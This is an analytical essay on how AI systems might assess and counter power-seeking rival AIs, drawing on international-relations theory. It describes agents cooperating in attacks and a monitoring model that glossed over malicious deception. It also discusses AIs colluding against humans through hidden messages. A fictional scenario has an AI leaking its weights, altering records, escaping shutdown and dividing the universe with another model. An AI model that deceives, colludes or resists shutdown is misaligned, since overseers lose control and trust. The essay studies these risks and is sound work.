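After one agent accidentally posted in another's name, several began to sign messages cryptographically so that readers could confirm that the same agent had written them. By the end of 13 July, at least 19 agents had published keys. A signature identifies the sender but doesn't show whether the sender means well, and at least one agent appears to have acted on a signed message without checking it.

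About 95% of the attackers were copies of one unreleased model, and nearly all the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the incident is weak evidence about how different AI systems would treat each other. Sol accounted for about 10% of the message-board transcripts METR received but only about 5% of the attackers. It may have been less willing to join, or it may just have been running at different times. Training may also explain the cooperation. A researcher told METR that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in some situations, and the agents may have taken messages from their peers as instructions.

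METR's own method produced a further piece of evidence. The transcripts were too long for people to read, so the investigators had copies of Sol analyse them. They found that Sol would often adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about, without criticism. In one case it failed to make clear that an agent had done something plainly malicious and deceptive. METR saw no specific sign that Sol was lying, but could not rule it out. A judging system with the same habit would underestimate b, the chance of a power bid, whenever it relied on a rival's own account of its behaviour. It also means that METR's picture of the agents may be too kind to them. (OpenAI could remove confidential details from the report, though METR says that it removed nothing else that was important to the conclusions.)

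### A taste for AI-written text

Sol's leniency could be part of a wider tendency to favour what other models write. In *AI-AI Bias* (2024), Walter Laurito and colleagues had models choose between products, and between research papers, based on one description by a person and one by a model. The models mostly preferred whatever the AI had described. To check that the AI descriptions weren't simply better, the researchers also had human assistants choose, without telling them who had written what. They counted a preference as bias only if the models favoured AI text more often than people did.

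The descriptions came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both now very old. Later work on the same data makes loyalty a less likely explanation. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) compared the models that wrote the descriptions with the models that chose between them, and found no detectable extra preference for a model's own writing. If loyalty did influence the choices, it would have to be loyalty to AI systems in general.

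Other studies do find that models favour their own work. Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng reported in 2024 that models rated their own summaries above those of other models and of people, and that this preference grew stronger as the models became better at recognising their own writing. Koki Wataoka and colleagues offered a simpler explanation the same year. They found that a model gives higher marks than people do to text it can easily predict, whoever wrote it. Since a model can usually predict its own writing easily, this preference would look like favouritism. It could also explain why Goel and colleagues found that models give higher marks to similar models.

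None of this work measures whether a model sees a text's author as a threat, and a model could prefer a text while still distrusting its author. But the bias could affect how a judging system reads a rival's promises. Suppose one rival describes its plans in its own words and another does so through a human spokesman. If the judging system finds the first statement more convincing because a model wrote it, it will misjudge the rivals' intentions even though it has no goal of helping either.

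### An experiment that would separate the four factors

Testing Walt's factors would require giving a model something to lose and more than one rival. Suppose a judging model runs a long task, such as maintaining a catalogue of seeds, on 500 chips in a simulated data centre. Two other systems, A and B, are each trying to gain control of the whole centre, and either could take the 500 chips if it succeeded. The judging model also has 100 spare chips. It can lend them to a group resisting A or a group resisting B, give them to A or B, or keep them.

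The researchers would describe each rival with four facts, choosing the low or high version of each at random.

| Factor | Low version | High version |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregate power | Controls 1,000 chips | Controls 10,000 chips |
| Proximity | Has no account on the judging model's servers | Has an administrator's account there |
| Offensive capability | Fails most exercises in disabling other agents | Passes most of them |
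| Perceived intentions | Kept all ten agreements with other agents | Broke six of ten |

There are 16 possible rivals, ranging from weak, distant, harmless and honest to strong, close, dangerous and dishonest. Each fact is chosen at random, independently of the others, so a rival with many chips is no more likely than one with few to have broken its promises. Payne's crises and the Diplomacy games did not separate the facts in this way. The promises should also be ones made to third parties, because if the rival had broken promises to the judging model, the model's opposition could be retaliation.

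Suppose the judging model lends its chips against one of the two rivals in each of 1,000 trials. The rivals will have different numbers of chips in about 500 of them. If the model ignores aggregate power, it will oppose the rival with more chips in about half of those 500, give or take 4.4 percentage points. Opposing that rival in 60% of them would therefore be clear evidence that aggregate power affects its choice. The same trials would also test the other three factors. They should use many different wordings, because 1,000 trials of one wording would only show how the model responds to that wording.

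Walt's theory predicts that all four factors will increase opposition. If only aggregate power does, the older balance-of-power theory describes the model's behavior better. Gifts to the stronger or more hostile rival would count as bandwagoning. Walt would expect these gifts to become more common when the groups resisting the rivals were too weak to win, and the researchers could check whether they did.

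The experiment could also check whether the factors add or multiply. Suppose a rival's chance of success, s, is 60% with many chips and 20% with few, and the judging model would lose 0.5 if the rival won. Under the threat formula, having many chips raises the threat from 0.02 to 0.06 for a rival with a 20% chance of making a bid, but only from 0.001 to 0.003 for one with a 1% chance. The number of chips should therefore matter much more when both rivals are untrustworthy than when both are honest. Both would be untrustworthy in only a quarter of the trials, so this comparison would take about 4,000 trials to reach the precision of the first one. The story would also have to change slightly so that the model knew the rivals might never make a bid.

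Some changes would address problems in the existing studies. To test whether it matters that a rival is an AI, the researchers could describe some rivals as teams of people, as the replication of the peer-preservation study did. To test whether the judging model treats copies of itself differently from other models, they could tell it that a rival runs on the same weights as it does, on a related model's weights or on those of another developer's model. They would also need to check for evaluation awareness, for instance by comparing trials in which the model's reasoning mentions a test with those in which it doesn't.

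Giving the model a real stake is harder. If a prompt says the model will lose its chips, the model may respond as it would to fiction. Researchers could instead train an open-weight model for a long time to keep its task going, and introduce the rivals only after it makes sacrifices to do so in unrelated situations. They would have to keep this model in a sealed environment, since they would be deliberately creating a system that resists losing resources.

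The researchers need a separate test for imitation, because the models' training data includes Walt, his critics and many novels about dangerous machines. In some trials, the researchers could make a rival strong, close, well armed and unreliable, but say that it would double the seed catalogue's chips if it won. A model that is pursuing its task should support this rival, provided that the promise of more chips is credible. Independent software that visibly controls the chips could guarantee the promise. If the model still opposes the rival, it is probably repeating what its training data says about threats.

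## Combining the factors, and what a judging system does next

A judging system that had estimated every term in the threat formula, b × s × (q − v), would still have to decide what to do. It might have good reasons to do nothing, or even to help the rival.

### One rival, three judges

In this example, which uses invented numbers, three systems know that a rival has a 50% chance of making a power bid. System A has good prospects under the present order and goals unlike the rival's. System B is an older model from the rival's family. Its developer plans to retire it, so it expects little from the present order, but the rival shares some of its goals. System C is like A, except that it runs in the rival's cluster, where a bid is twice as likely to succeed against it.

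| System | Chance that a bid succeeds (s) | Baseline value (q) | Value if the rival wins (v) | Threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.04 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.20 |

A and C would lose from a bid, and C would lose twice as much as A. B would gain, so it has a reason to help the rival. If B's help raised the rival's chance of success against A from 0.4 to 0.6, the threat to A would rise to 0.15. A therefore has to judge B as well as the rival.

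If A misread b as 0.05 instead of 0.5, it would put the threat at 0.01 and probably ignore it. A 20% error in s would move the figure only to 0.08 or 0.12. A tenfold error in s would distort the result just as much as one in b, but A can check s by counting chips and testing hacking skill, while a rival that hides its intentions well might easily look ten times safer than it is.

In *Uncertainty, Threat, and International Security*, Savic and Shirkey reach nearly the opposite conclusion about states. In their model, uncertainty about a rising state's capabilities causes more trouble than uncertainty about its intentions. A government that knows an opponent's strength can work out how large a response it would need if the opponent proved hostile, but if it knows only that the opponent is hostile, it can't tell how much to spend. They cite the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. In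 their account, Ronald Reagan accepted it without trusting Soviet intentions because each side could monitor the other's progress.

Both conclusions can hold, because they concern different decisions. A's estimate of b largely determines whether it should resist, and its estimate of s determines how much help it needs. If A knew the rival was hostile but not whether it had 1,000 chips or 10,000, A wouldn't know how many partners to look for.

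### Leaving the work to others

Suppose A could mount a defence that cut the rival's chance of success from 0.4 to 0.1, but would lose 0.03 by doing so. A's expected loss from the rival would fall from 0.10 to 0.025, so the defence is well worth mounting. But A would do better still if another system bore that 0.03 loss.

*Chain Gangs and Passed Bucks* (Christensen and Snyder, 1990) explains when states give in to this temptation, known as buck-passing. In 1936, when German troops entered the Rhineland, the French foreign minister told the British prime minister that this was Britain's chance to take the lead. In 1939, Stalin declared that the Soviet Union would not take risks on other countries' behalf. Each government hoped to save money and lives, or to come out stronger after the others had exhausted themselves.

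If a second system is in A's position, either system's defence would protect both, and each would prefer that the other act. If they can't communicate and both follow the same strategy, each will act 60% of the time, because at that rate neither can gain by acting more or less often. That leaves a 16% chance that neither acts. With ten such systems, each acts only about 10% of the time, and the chance that nobody acts rises to 36%. Game theorists call this the volunteer's dilemma, and it shows that a world with more potential defenders is not necessarily safer. AI systems may be able to avoid it in a way that the governments of the 1930s could not, by using a short program they can all read to pick a defender at random.

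In 1914 the same European powers had made the opposite mistake. They had committed themselves so firmly to their allies that one country's war drew in the rest. Christensen and Snyder call this chain-ganging. Raymond Poincaré, then French prime minister, had told the Russian ambassador in 1912 that if Russia went to war, France would too.

Christensen and Snyder trace the difference to beliefs about attack and defence. Before 1914 most soldiers expected quick victories, so an ally left alone might fall before help came. In the late 1930s governments remembered the trenches and expected any attacker to get stuck. Both beliefs were almost the reverse of the truth. Haas puts more weight on the distrust between communists and capitalists in the 1930s, but Christensen and Snyder point out that republican France and autocratic Russia had formed a close alliance before 1914.

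AI systems could make either mistake. A system that expects a power bid to take months and exhaust the rival will tend to wait and watch. One that expects it to take an afternoon has reason to commit to partners in advance, and may then have to follow a reckless partner into a fight it didn't want.

### Waiting for better evidence

Savic and Shirkey doubt that buck-passing was the main problem in the 1930s. In their model, governments are more tempted to put off dealing with a threat than to pass it to someone else. They argue that Britain and France each delayed while they rearmed, hoping to be in a better position to confront Germany in 1940 than in 1936 or 1938.

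Delay can be sensible. Suppose the rival will do nothing for six months, and A will know for certain by then whether it intends to make a bid. If the defence would still work equally well, A should wait. Its expected loss would be 0.04, compared with 0.055 if it acted at once, because half the time it would not need the defence. But if the rival grew so much in those six months that the defence could cut the rival's chance of success only to 0.3, A's expected loss from waiting would be 0.09, which is worse than acting at once. The faster the rival grows, the more A stands to lose by waiting for evidence.

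### Joining the rival

System B faces no threat. If it helps the rival, it is doing what Schweller called "bandwagoning for profit" and has judged its own interests correctly.

Even A might change sides if the rival offered it enough. Its baseline is 0.6, so a promise of 0.7 would make the rival's victory a gain for A, if A could believe the promise. Savic and Shirkey also expect a state to side with a rising power more readily if it depends on that power's trade, investment or aid and has no substitute. Several countries in East Central Europe depended on Germany in this way in the 1930s. An AI system that got all its computing power from the rival's owner would be in a similar position.

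Resistance can also become useless. In *The Security Curve and the Structure of International Politics*, Fiammenghi argues that a state gaining power first becomes safer, because it can attract allies and deter enemies. Beyond a certain point, its allies leave and its enemies combine, so further growth makes it less safe. France was the strongest state in Europe in 1807 but less secure than it had been in 1739. If the state keeps growing, it may pass his "absolute security threshold", beyond which no coalition can stop it and other states come to terms with it. Macedonia and Rome both became too strong for the Greek city-states to resist.

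The formula gives a similar result if the rival's chance of success, s, depends on the resources on each side. Let R be the rival's resources and C the combined resources of everyone resisting it, and assume s = R² / (R² + C²). Suppose the others have already committed 100 units, and A can add 50 at a cost of 0.03.

| Rival's resources | s if A stays out | s if A resists | Threat if A stays out | Reduction if A resists |
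|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.010 | 0.005 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.125 | 0.048 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.248 | 0.003 |

Resisting is worthwhile for A only when the rival has 100 units. With 20 units, the rival would probably fail even if A didn't resist. With 1,000, A is in the most danger, but resisting would help it least because the rival would almost certainly win anyway.

Under this rule, A should resist while the rival has between about 58 and 260 units. At the rate the American economy gained on the European Union's in the 1990s, the rival would take about 120 years to pass through that range. If its resources doubled every four months and the others' stayed the same, it would take less than nine months, so AI systems that hesitate may not get the second chance that states usually get.

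### How often balancing has worked

Scholars disagree about how often states have stopped a rising power, partly because they count different things. Most states in Napoleon's Europe sided with France at some point, which looks like a failure of balancing. Fiammenghi replies that Denmark's choice mattered much less than Austria's, Britain's or Russia's, and that those three repeatedly endangered France.

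The setting seems to matter a great deal. Levy and Thompson (2010), in *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, found that over the last five centuries states often formed coalitions against dominant land powers in Europe, but far less often against the leading sea power. As the leading sea power grew stronger, the coalitions against it became fewer and smaller, and more states allied with it than against it. They argue that this is because sea powers want access to markets more than they want other great powers' territory.

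Evidence from outside Europe fits the theory less well. *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007) extended the inquiry across world history, and Fiammenghi cites a companion book, edited by three of the same scholars, for cases outside Europe in which balancing failed across a whole system of states. Duck of Minerva's *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?* summarises a review of four books, which concludes that the evidence contradicts the stronger versions of the theory but might be compatible with a weaker one.

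None of this gives a success rate that would carry over to AI systems. But a judging system that counted on others to join it, because states usually balance, would be relying mostly on the history of one continent. Levy and Thompson's result also suggests asking whether the rival is more like a sea power or a land power. Other systems may prefer to work with a rival that mainly seeks customers, as a sea power does, and have more reason to combine against one that seeks their chips, which makes it more like a land power.

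### Bargains and why they fail

Fighting wastes resources, so two rivals should usually be able to find a division that both prefer to fighting. Political scientists call this reasoning the bargaining model of war. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* uses it to ask whether AI systems and humans would fight, but doesn't extend it to conflict between two AI systems.

Let the two sides be X and Y. X would win a war with probability p, the winner would take everything, and the war would destroy a fraction d of it. Fighting is then worth p(1 − d) to X and (1 − p)(1 − d) to Y. Both prefer peace if X's share lies between

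p(1 − d) and 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d)

If p is 50% and d is 20%, X should accept anything above 0.4 and Y should concede anything up to 0.6. Goldstein's text gives the upper limit as (1 − p)(1 − d), but that is what war is worth to Y, so the limit is 1 minus that amount. The gap between the limits always equals d, so the more a war would destroy, the more room there is for a deal.

A deal may still fail because the sides disagree about who would win. If each thinks its own chance is 70%, each will insist on at least 0.56 of the total, and both demands can't be met. Goldstein expects such disagreements between humans and AI systems because benchmarks don't translate into odds of victory, no earlier war offers guidance, and the two sides may reason very differently. Two AI systems might reason more alike, which would help, but they would also have no earlier wars to learn from, and each would have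 a motive to bluff. A system may also be unable to prove its strength without losing it, because if it revealed a flaw it could exploit in its rival, the rival could repair it.

Even if both sides agree about the odds, one may not trust the other to keep the bargain. This is a commitment problem, usually caused by a shift in power. Suppose X and Y are equal today, but Y's chance of winning will soon rise to 90%, and the later period matters ten times as much as the present. If X fights now, it expects 0.4 of everything, or 4.4 units out of 11. If it makes peace, Y can later demand at least 0.72, which leaves X no more than 0.28. Even if Y gives up everything in the first period, X gets at most 1 + 2.8 = 3.8 units. X therefore attacks, although a permanent equal split would have given each side 5.5.

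Goldstein gives Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor as an example of such preventive action. He argues that sudden shifts in power are the most dangerous, because the sides can adjust their bargain to gradual ones. He also notes that some bargains themselves shift power. Two AI systems dividing a data centre would have this problem if whichever got more chips could use them to take the rest.

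Savic and Shirkey conclude that all balancing comes from commitment problems. If a rising state could bind itself never to use its new power against its neighbours, they would have no reason to arm or form alliances. An AI system that could bind itself this way could grow without alarming anyone, so such a commitment would be very valuable.

Rivals that end up fighting may still be able to limit the damage. Goldstein borrows Thomas Schelling's idea that enemies limit wars by settling on obvious stopping places, such as a coastline or the first use of nuclear weapons. In Goldstein's example, a side benefits from holding back only if the other side is more than 50% likely to do the same. He fears that humans and AI systems would share too few of these stopping places. Two AI systems might agree more easily on some, such as a rule against altering each other's weights.

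### Merging goals and building a successor

A government that signs a treaty can't rewrite itself so that it will want to keep the treaty, but AI systems might be able to do something close to that. Two systems could hand control of a shared resource to a program that both had inspected, or build a successor that pursued both their goals and give it everything they had.

The Egyptian–Syrian union of 1958 broke up after three years, partly because Syria still had officers who could take power back. AI systems that merged could delete their original separate versions, which would make leaving much harder. But they would have to do this at the same time, since whichever went first would be vulnerable to the other, and a system that had hidden a copy of itself could still leave.

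The successor's goals would also need careful drafting. A weighted sum of both systems' goals could leave one system with nothing. If each system gets one unit of value from every chip, and the weights are 0.51 and 0.49, the successor will do best by using every chip for the first system's goal. The parties would be safer with a rule that divided the chips themselves. They would also have to know how to build a system that reliably followed such a rule. If the two systems had ended up with goals nobody intended, their own developers would have failed to solve that problem.

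### Whether rival AIs would combine against humans

Some writers on AI safety have hoped that humans could stay in control by playing AI systems off against one another. They argue that if the systems distrust each other as much as they distrust people, each should be willing to report the others.

Critics of this plan expect the systems to ally against humans instead, mainly because the systems could negotiate with each other in ways humans could not. Two advanced systems could exchange thousands of proposals while a human committee was still reading the first. They might hide messages in ordinary text, inspect each other's code or predict each other well. Humans could do none of this reliably, so the systems would keep settling terms without them. Similarly, European governments that were bitter rivals met in Berlin in 1884 and 1885 and agreed on rules for claiming African territory, without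 any African government taking part.

The reply also comes from colonial history. European powers repeatedly fought one another for colonies, and in North America many Native nations chose sides between the British and the French, which could affect how they fared. The critics answer that few of the colonised ended up better off, however well they chose. Both sides seem right about the history, since the strong did compete with one another but their rivalry gave the weak only limited protection.

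Humans would start with advantages that colonised peoples lacked. They own the data centres, decide which systems to run together and have courts that could enforce a promised reward. A conspiracy also needs every member to stay silent. If each of twenty systems has an independent 5% chance of reporting the plan, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. Copies of one model are not independent, though, and may all report it or all keep quiet. The reward would have to be attractive, and people may be unwilling to promise an ambitious system as much as its fellow conspirators would.

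### A fictional contest between superhuman AIs

AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) imagines such a contest in detail. It is a variation on the forecasting group's *AI 2027* in which the leading company has two close competitors and its most capable model resists being shut down.

That model, Agent-4, has developed its own goals and expects its developer, OpenBrain, to find out. It therefore lets Chinese hackers steal its weights, which reach Deep-1, China's leading model. Deep-1 also has goals its developer didn't intend. It starts a few copies of Agent-4, evades its developer's monitoring to talk to them, and decides to cooperate. Elara-3, a model from the American company Elaris Labs, serves its developers honestly and opposes Agent-4.

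| | Deep-1 judging Agent-4 | Elara-3 judging Agent-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregate power | Has valuable research knowledge but needs Deep-1's chips | More capable than Elara-3, and later hosted by several governments |
| Proximity | Runs on machines that Deep-1 manages | Can influence the officials who decide Elara-3's future |
| Offensive capability | A superhuman hacker, useful against the United States | A superhuman hacker that later gains access to weapons |
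| Perceived intentions | Wants power but can't take it alone | Works against the people Elara-3 serves |
| Baseline value | Low, because the United States is likely to win | High, if humans stay in control |

Deep-1 has little reason to think that Agent-4 shares its goals. It allies with Agent-4 mostly because it expects to end up powerless without help, so even a small share of a joint victory is an improvement. The alliance lasts because neither system can seize power alone. To guard against betrayal, they combine hundreds of thousands of their copies into one organisation.

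Perceived intentions and a high baseline explain Elara-3's opposition. The American government has Elara-3 and Agent-4 test each other, with access to each other's memories and logs. Elara-3 correctly concludes that Agent-4 is hostile, but it can't prove this to the human experts because Agent-4 has altered its records and is casting suspicion on Elara-3. The president orders Agent-4 shut down anyway. It escapes, publishes its weights and persuades more than a dozen governments to use it. Agent-4 and Deep-2, an improved Deep-1, gain control of weapons in several countries, but they still estimate only a 10% chance of a successful takeover.

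After an Iranian drone attack on a data centre fails to start a world war, Deep-2 and Agent-4 offer Elara-3 a deal. Deep-2 will get 50% of the universe beyond Earth, Agent-4 will get 25%, and Elara-3 will hold the other 25% for the United States and its allies. Elara-3 tells the White House, which accepts. The other two hide the terms from their host governments.

The deal is surprisingly generous to the weaker side. In Goldstein's model, a side with a 10% chance of winning could get 75% of what was at stake only if the war would destroy at least 72% of it. The story explains most of this gap by making Elara-3 averse to destruction and risk, while its opponents are willing to gamble. A system that cares about the people who would die in a war can therefore get a worse bargain than its strength would suggest.

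None of the three trusts the others to keep the agreement. At first, governments shut down about 90% of the world's AI computing power and inspect what remains. Over the following year, the AI systems design a successor, Consensus-1, to enforce the deal, and factories produce chips that can run only Consensus-1. Consensus-1 works as intended. Deep-2 and Agent-4 leave for space, Elara-3 helps overthrow the Chinese government, and humanity permanently loses three-quarters of what it might have had.

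The story shows that Walt's factors can fit together in a coherent plot, but it isn't evidence that real systems would behave this way, because the author chose what each system wanted and how well it judged the others. He borrowed the idea of Consensus-1 from *AI 2027* after running into problems with two other endings, one without it and one in which it protected the interests of many countries. Daniel Kokotajlo, another member of the AI Futures Project, thought the events were a little too fast and too optimistic. The author also thought the treaty might plausibly collapse, and that Agent-4 and Deep-2 would then attempt their takeover after all. He wrote the version in which the treaty holds largely because that was easier to model.
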